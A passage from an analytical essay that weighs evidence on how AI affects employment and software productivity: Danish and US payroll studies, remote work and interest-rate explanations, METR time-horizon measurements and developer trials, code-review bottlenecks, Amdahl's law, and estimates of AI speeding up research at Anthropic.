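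(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.18 ÷ 0.964 ≈ 19%

So this person should lower their belief by about one percentage point, even though the study is one of the most careful in the field. It measures the size of the effect in 2024 precisely, but people who hold either view would expect nearly the same effect for that year.

The study is stronger evidence against bolder forecasts, such as a 2022 prediction that chatbots would visibly change office workers' pay or hours within a few years. If that prediction were right, an effect by the end of 2024 would have been about as likely as not. The probability of finding no effect is then 0.5 instead of 0.9, and belief in the forecast falls from 20% to about 11%. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that chatbots themselves would quickly upend office work, but weak evidence against the view that later systems will.

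The central bank's finding instead favors the fast view, but it too is weak evidence, because a slow-camp economist can accept that some small firms hire less while total employment holds up. If the finding is one and a half times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view, again an illustrative figure, it would raise the probability of the fast view from 19% to about 26%. Someone who doubts the two-year trend should use a ratio nearer to 1.

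### When more nulls would become telling

Repeating the Danish comparison will get harder. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), 59% of Danish firms now use AI, and Bonin and colleagues think that by 2025 the firms still without it were no longer a credible comparison group. A future study could find no effect only because it lacked a suitable comparison group. Tracking the share of all hours worked in the 11 occupations avoids this problem because it doesn't require a group of non-users.

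Suppose a forecaster in the fast camp predicts that this share will drop from 20% to below 16% by the end of 2029, with most of the drop coming late because she expects AI progress to accelerate. The table gives illustrative probabilities that no clear fall will have appeared by the end of each year. It also gives the probability that someone who initially thought her forecast had a 20% chance of being right should then assign to it.

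| No clear fall by the end of | Probability if the forecast is right | Probability if the slow view is right | Belief in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 2026 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 16% |
| 2027 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 13% |
| 2028 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 7% |
| 2029 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1% |

Each row covers the whole period up to that date, so the calculation starts from 20% every time. Multiplying the rows together would wrongly count the same evidence more than once, because a share that has not moved by 2027 had not moved by 2026 either. The last probability is above zero because a real change may not show up in the statistics. The slow view's probabilities fall a little each year because a recession or outsourcing could also reduce the share.

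If hours stayed steady from 2024 to 2026, her forecast would fall by about 3 points, and three more steady years would lower it by another 15. Most of the evidence arrives shortly before the deadline, and a forecast without a deadline would never reach that period.

Some people expect large changes to come later still. Krogstrup said in an interview, relayed by ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה*, that the central bank expects no material effect on Denmark's overall figures until at least the end of 2028, though particular groups may suffer "pockets of unemployment". Someone who agrees with that timing but expects a transformation in the 2030s should barely change their forecast if hours stay steady before 2029.

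### Whether early data can count at all

Doug Elmendorf, an economist who once directed the US Congressional Budget Office, said in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks it very likely that many people will lose their jobs to AI over the next couple of decades, but he expects most of them to find new work. In terms of Bayes' rule, he is claiming that the likelihood ratio of present labour data is close to 1.

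The slow camp can reply that a view is poorly supported if no early data can count against it, and that confident forecasts have been wrong before. Chicago Booth Review recalls that in 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Employment figures from 1967 could not have refuted him, and in the meantime he might have persuaded a government to prepare for a world without work. But because Simon gave a date, everyone could see by 1985 that he had been wrong.

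The arithmetic supports part of each argument. With the first set of figures, a clear effect on pay by 2024 had a probability of 0.1 on the fast view and 0.02 on the slow view. Finding one would have raised belief in the fast view from 20% to 56%, whereas finding none lowered it to 19%. It is reasonable to react strongly to one result and weakly to the other if both sides expected the second. But nobody can consistently treat an effect as confirmation and its absence as meaningless, because if its absence had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so would its presence. A member of the fast camp who welcomes the central bank's finding as an early sign of rapid change therefore has to count Humlum and Vestergaard's as at least slight evidence against the fast view.

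Elmendorf is right about this evidence, since we can learn little about 2035 from 2024 data. But his argument only explains why the data don't refute a forecast, without giving any reason to believe it. Someone who gives the fast view a high probability needs other evidence, such as trends in what AI systems can do, and should be able to name a year when they would give up that view if employment still hadn't changed.

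## US payroll data: fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Humlum and Vestergaard's main comparison in Denmark covered people who already had jobs, so it couldn't detect harm to people who weren't hired. In the United States, the best-known evidence that AI is hurting workers concerns that group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked at workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment in this group was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment among people the same age in other occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

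### How the gap is calculated

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a new ADP client would not look like a burst of hiring. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers then ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

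Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 they had at the start. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. Only about half of this gap comes from a fall in employment. The rest comes from growth in the other occupations that the exposed ones didn't match.

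### From 13% to 19%

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13%. The November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported 16%, and the August 2026 version reports 19%. The 19% can't be compared directly with the earlier figures because it measures something different. The 13% and 16% came from a statistical model that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. The 19% comes from the simple comparison described above. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

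The within-firm estimates have become less certain. For the latest version, the researchers improved how they match occupations to exposure scores and filled in some of the job titles that were missing for about 30% of the sample. Under the original selection rules, the new data reduced the estimated fall for the most exposed group from 11.7 log points to 5.3 (a log point is roughly one per cent). If there were no true gap, chance alone would produce an estimate that large about a quarter of the time. The estimated fall for the second most exposed group rose from 10.5 log points to 12.8. Looser selection rules give falls of 6.8 and 11.3 log points for the two groups, both statistically significant.

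Within firms, the most exposed jobs now show the smaller fall, which fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that, because these estimates are sensitive, it is legitimate to question how much of the pattern AI has caused.

### Less hiring, not more layoffs

The gap comes from slower hiring of young workers rather than from layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever someone new appeared on a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. Both have become less common since 2022 for workers of every age. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, but hiring fell further in exposed jobs than in others.

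Base pay hardly diverged for either existing staff or new recruits. But the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are highly exposed.

The most direct evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data that distinguish conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude. Each standard deviation increase in that tendency (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with a fall of about 10%. The association weakens with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Young workers' employment showed no such fall in occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude.

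Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. But that pattern is no longer statistically significant once they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, so it may only reflect a few years of weak employment for graduates.

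### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

The same problem affects the main result. Highly exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. Without adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant.

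It isn't clear which figure is closer to AI's true effect. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of that effect and the true figure is nearer 18. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, it is nearer 9. But problems specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation, because in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew in the least exposed.

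The trends also began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained ground on those in the least exposed jobs, by about 13 points by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of these to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and point out that the other 17 took the exposed jobs well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. This is good evidence that the fall did more than reverse the boom, but it doesn't identify what caused the later part.

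The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms with more AI-exposed jobs than the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The survey estimate's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of about 1 point for the most exposed jobs.

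The gap is similar in the two sources for professional services, information and finance, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. The results differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows the most exposed young workers pulling far ahead and the payrolls show them slightly behind. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers, since the raw counts give an overall gap of nearly 5 points. The finding is therefore most believable for young people in white-collar industries, and the evidence doesn't justify applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

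### The same fall in Denmark, but not because of adopters

Early-career employment also fell in several of the Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Overall, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Unlike the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workplaces had taken up AI. They found no faster fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, and could rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point.

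Even if a fall that large had occurred at all of the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption would account for about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the total. This is the best evidence that something other than chatbot use was reducing the number of young workers.

The Danish finding does not fully rule out an effect of AI on young workers' employment, because comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. The American gap also kept growing after the Danish data end, and the Danish central bank's later study of small firms suggests there is such an effect.

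Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't repeat the Danish test because ADP conceals the identity of its clients. Instead they grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least. States differ in many other ways, so this is a poor substitute for knowing what each firm did.

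### Remote work

Junior employees take up senior colleagues' time at first and become more capable later. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home makes hiring them less worthwhile for employers, because beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and learn more slowly. They cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues got 18% more feedback on their work, with the largest gains among the youngest.

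The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler compared rankings of occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI, and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If a study measures only AI exposure, an effect that appears to come from AI may therefore come from remote work.

To separate AI from remote work, the researchers assembled records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. An occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work each predict a fall in junior hiring when considered alone. For example, financial analysts can work from home far more easily than construction carpenters, and by 2025 about one in 20 new analyst posts had shifted from a junior to a senior hire, relative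 to carpentry. When the researchers put both measures into the same model, the association with remote work remained, while the one with AI shrank, often to a level indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on the ADP data and got the opposite result. The association with AI grew stronger, and the association with remote work disappeared. They aren't certain why. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler define juniors by role and work history, while the payroll study defines them by age.

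Because the two measures overlap so much, the result depends heavily on the few occupations where they differ. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, for example, are exposed to AI but mostly have to be at their workplace. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs even among occupations that nobody can do from home. Remote work does not easily explain that, so I would not treat it as the whole cause in ADP's firms, though it may well be part of the cause.

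Timing is a problem for both explanations. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. But remote work became common in 2020, when employment of young people in exposed jobs was rising relative to that of other workers. Deming also suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work made routine office tasks machine-readable. If he is right, it may not be possible to separate their contributions to the gap cleanly.

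### Interest rates and a slow job market

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which fits the early start of the decline better than ChatGPT's release does. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google offered this explanation soon after the first version of the payroll study appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, which hurts people looking for a first job most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. The most sensitive occupations include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for the measure barely changed the gap, from 17.9 points to 17.8. They acknowledge that the measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work. The later history is more persuasive,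 since the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

A general shortage of openings could still explain part of the gap. People usually enter graduate jobs at 22 or later, so when hiring slumps, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in those jobs falls especially quickly. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where many people start younger.

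### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be struggling to find work. Fairlie and Wu looked for this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and focused on June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

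Unemployment among these graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

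This is evidence against the claim that AI has shut graduates out of work altogether. It is weaker evidence against the payroll finding, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. The survey also includes few people in any narrow group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy to track young workers by occupation.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young non-graduates. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the cause, since non-graduates are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. That is a fair inference about the rise the two groups share, but AI could still have had an additional effect in particular occupations.

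### How a gap and a flat total can both be true

The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for disruption across the whole US labour market. Brookings, a think tank that worked with it, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed remarkably steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* adds that the Budget Lab found no unusual rise in the rate at which people change occupation. The lab's latest analysis, dated 14 October 2026, again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

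These results are compatible with the payroll study, as an example with 1,000 workers shows. In November 2022, 100 of them are aged 22 to 25 (the true share in the ADP sample is a little lower), and about 57 of those 100 work in the two most exposed groups of occupations. By June 2026, that number falls by 11%, to about 51, whereas growth of 10% would have raised it to about 63. The number of other young workers rises from 43 to 47, so the age group as a whole shrinks only from 100 to 98.

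Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the same period, from 1,000 to 1,060. The 12 missing jobs are therefore about 1% of the total, spread over more than three and a half years. Few economists would notice that in national figures, and the true national effect is probably smaller, because the gap is much weaker in the Census Bureau's survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread job loss as their first finding. The Yale analyses are strong evidence against mass displacement but provide little evidence either way about a group this small.

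### What employers report

Employers increasingly cite AI when they cut jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. According to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, it counted 116,175 in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of all announced cuts. The monthly average has roughly tripled, though the August 2026 count was only 3,462. Even the 2026 total equals about one in every 1,500 people in the US labour force.

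Employers have reasons to blame AI for layoffs whether or not it caused them. A company that hired too many people after the pandemic, or needs to protect its profits, may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. Clubic reports that Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A firm might also cut jobs to pay for AI, in which case AI led to the layoffs without taking over anyone's work.

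Surveys of managers suggest smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard cite one by Yotzov and colleagues in which many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much impact on employment. Neither kind of report is a good test of the payroll finding. Challenger counts people whom firms dismiss, but the gap consists of young people whom firms never hired, and companies don't have to announce that they aren't hiring.

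### What the gap implies for the forecasts

Employment among young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11% in 43 months. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 22% below its starting level by May 2030. Amodei forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go by then, so the decline would have to speed up sharply to match his forecast, even if AI caused all of it.

The gap is also consistent with the slow view, since earlier technologies hurt particular groups, such as telephone operators, while total employment grew. The finding is somewhat more likely if the fast view is right, because AI that will soon do most office work should probably be affecting beginners by now. But because the cause is disputed and the national surveys show much smaller effects, the finding justifies only a small shift towards the fast view.

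Economists disagree about whether AI or remote work explains why fewer young workers hold these jobs, but in either case a student choosing a first job has reason to prefer an employer whose senior staff are in the office. That employer will be better at training her if remote work is the problem, and if AI is, it will help her acquire the practical knowledge that AI seems slowest to replace.

### Results that would favour each reading

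The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes updated ADP figures on a public dashboard. A wider gap next year would count against interest rates as the cause, but it would not separate AI from remote work, since both could produce it. More specific results would be needed:

| Explanation for the gap | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| AI is doing junior staff's work | Heavy users of AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms with the same remote-work rules |
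| Remote work makes beginners costly to train | Firms that bring staff back to the office start hiring juniors again, whatever their use of AI |
| High interest rates or a general hiring slump | The gap narrows as hiring recovers across the economy |
| The pandemic harmed students' education | Later graduates, whose schooling suffered less, find work in exposed jobs more easily |
| ADP's clients are unusual | The Census Bureau's surveys for 2025 and 2026 still show only a small gap |

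The age at which the gap ends could also help identify its cause. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by 5 to 7 points relative to the least exposed fifth, depending on which firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues include. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant. The gap will inevitably spread somewhat to this group as people who missed out on these jobs at 23 get older. If it also opened among workers in their forties, who learned their jobs long before remote work was common, AI would become a much more likely cause.

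## Software development: from faster coding to finished products

Payroll records show how many people firms employ, but not how much those people produce. Software is a good place to measure output because developers keep their work in systems that record who changed what and when. It is also the field where generative AI is most advanced, so the fast camp's test results and the slow camp's counts of finished products cover the same occupation, which is unusual.

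### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for forecasts of rapid change is a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The version METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can mark.

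METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

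Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A system with a two-hour horizon and k = 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can do. People often mistake it for the time the system can work alone, but the system usually finishes several times faster than a person. The contractors came to each task without any background, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

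METR (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate it grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the last about 17-fold, so a forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on which starting date it uses.

### Why the latest values are unreliable

METR is running out of tasks that the best systems fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and when a system solves nearly every task, that length lies beyond the data. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos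 Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which changed the estimates again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the horizon in that range may therefore not represent the same improvement as a doubling elsewhere.

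In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

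Results on real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates imply a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours or less in October, far below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

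Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He is right about what AI can do now, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. His claim that real-world progress is much slower is less certain. He uses the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which grew slowly between June and October. But in October OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that success rate, which is below 80%, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, roughly METR's long-run pace.

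### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The slow camp's best-known evidence is a randomised trial, also by METR, that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

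The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, but it is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to report how long either had taken.

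*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked whether the tasks developers held back could matter that much. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the held-back tasks biased the result downwards. It doesn't show that the true speed-up was very large, although the tasks that developers refused to risk doing by hand may have been more extreme than any they submitted.

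### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

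The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in other developers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is clearly different from no effect. But these methods treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as unrelated to AI, so they probably understate the effect.

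Employees who have to double their number of pull requests can split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

The difficulty shifted to checking the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often,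 which suggests quality did not collapse, but this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

The company was close to an ideal customer for AI tools. It set no limit on their use, and its monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only about 12% in those begun before 2022, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A firm with mostly old software should expect smaller gains than this company got.

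### From lines of code to downloads

A pull request is only an intermediate step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

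| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The comparison is between people in different years, so some other change could look like an effect of AI. But the two groups' output was moving in parallel before adoption, and as a check, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. A general rise in activity also wouldn't easily explain the pattern in the table, because it would have raised releases along with everything else.

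They then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to attract users, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be useful without winning customers.

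Using another large dataset, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions (small blocks of code) in the programming language Python in the United States, but has raised the amount of code people contribute online by only 3.6%.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a new version of a program takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and release. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.4 weeks instead of four. The whole project then takes 6.4 weeks, so it goes 1.56 times as fast. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

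speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share gets done. The rest of the work isn't sped up, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

| Share of work sped up (p) | Speed-up if s is 10 | Speed-up if s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

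In the ten-week project, doubling the coding speed again, from ten times to twenty, would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.61. Cutting the other six weeks of work by a quarter instead would raise it to 2.04. The manager of a software team should therefore spend any additional money on reviewing and testing, and judge the result by what customers receive.

The formula assumes that every product needs the same mix of coding and other work. In practice people adjust, for instance by writing more code to try out ideas they would otherwise have argued about in meetings. Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a version of the formula that includes it:

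speed-up = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, this reduces to the simple formula. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 at each stage of software production, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort at later stages. If that value held for the whole ten-week project, the speed-up would be 1.7 instead of 1.56, and the ceiling would be about 2 instead of 1.7. The bottleneck is a little less restrictive than the simple formula implies, but it still limits the speed-up.

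### What AI companies report about their own research

Bottlenecks matter most inside the AI companies, since faster research there would bring better systems sooner. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Yet in April it had described AI's effect as "well short of a sustained" doubling of its overall pace of progress. All these figures are the company's own. The increase in code is compatible with the smaller effect on overall progress if coding was about half of the work, because then even instant coding could at most double the pace.

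Kwa argues that the eightfold rise implies more than that. With σ at zero, people who used to spend half their time coding could never produce more than twice as much code, because each piece would still need the same amount of other work. An eightfold rise therefore means the mix of work has changed or much of the new code is worth little. Assuming the code is as good as before, he calculates that researchers became about 2.8 times as productive. He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

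The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is its assumption about quality. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written almost twice as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If code at Anthropic were padded to the same degree, his estimate would fall to about two. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. His estimate also covers only people's productivity, and AI research needs computing power as well. By one rule of thumb that he cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up AI research as a whole by a factor of 1.8, which is consistent with what Anthropic said in April.

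METR, an outside group, later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing test results for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewing staff. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

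Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, which it reaches when AI lets it make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August it said it had not reached that threshold. METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

This is the strongest evidence from software for forecasts of rapid change, and it surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

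The estimate is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

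Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight. People misjudged their own speed in the 2025 trial, and even if each employee works faster, the company still has to wait for experiments to run.

### How each camp uses the formula

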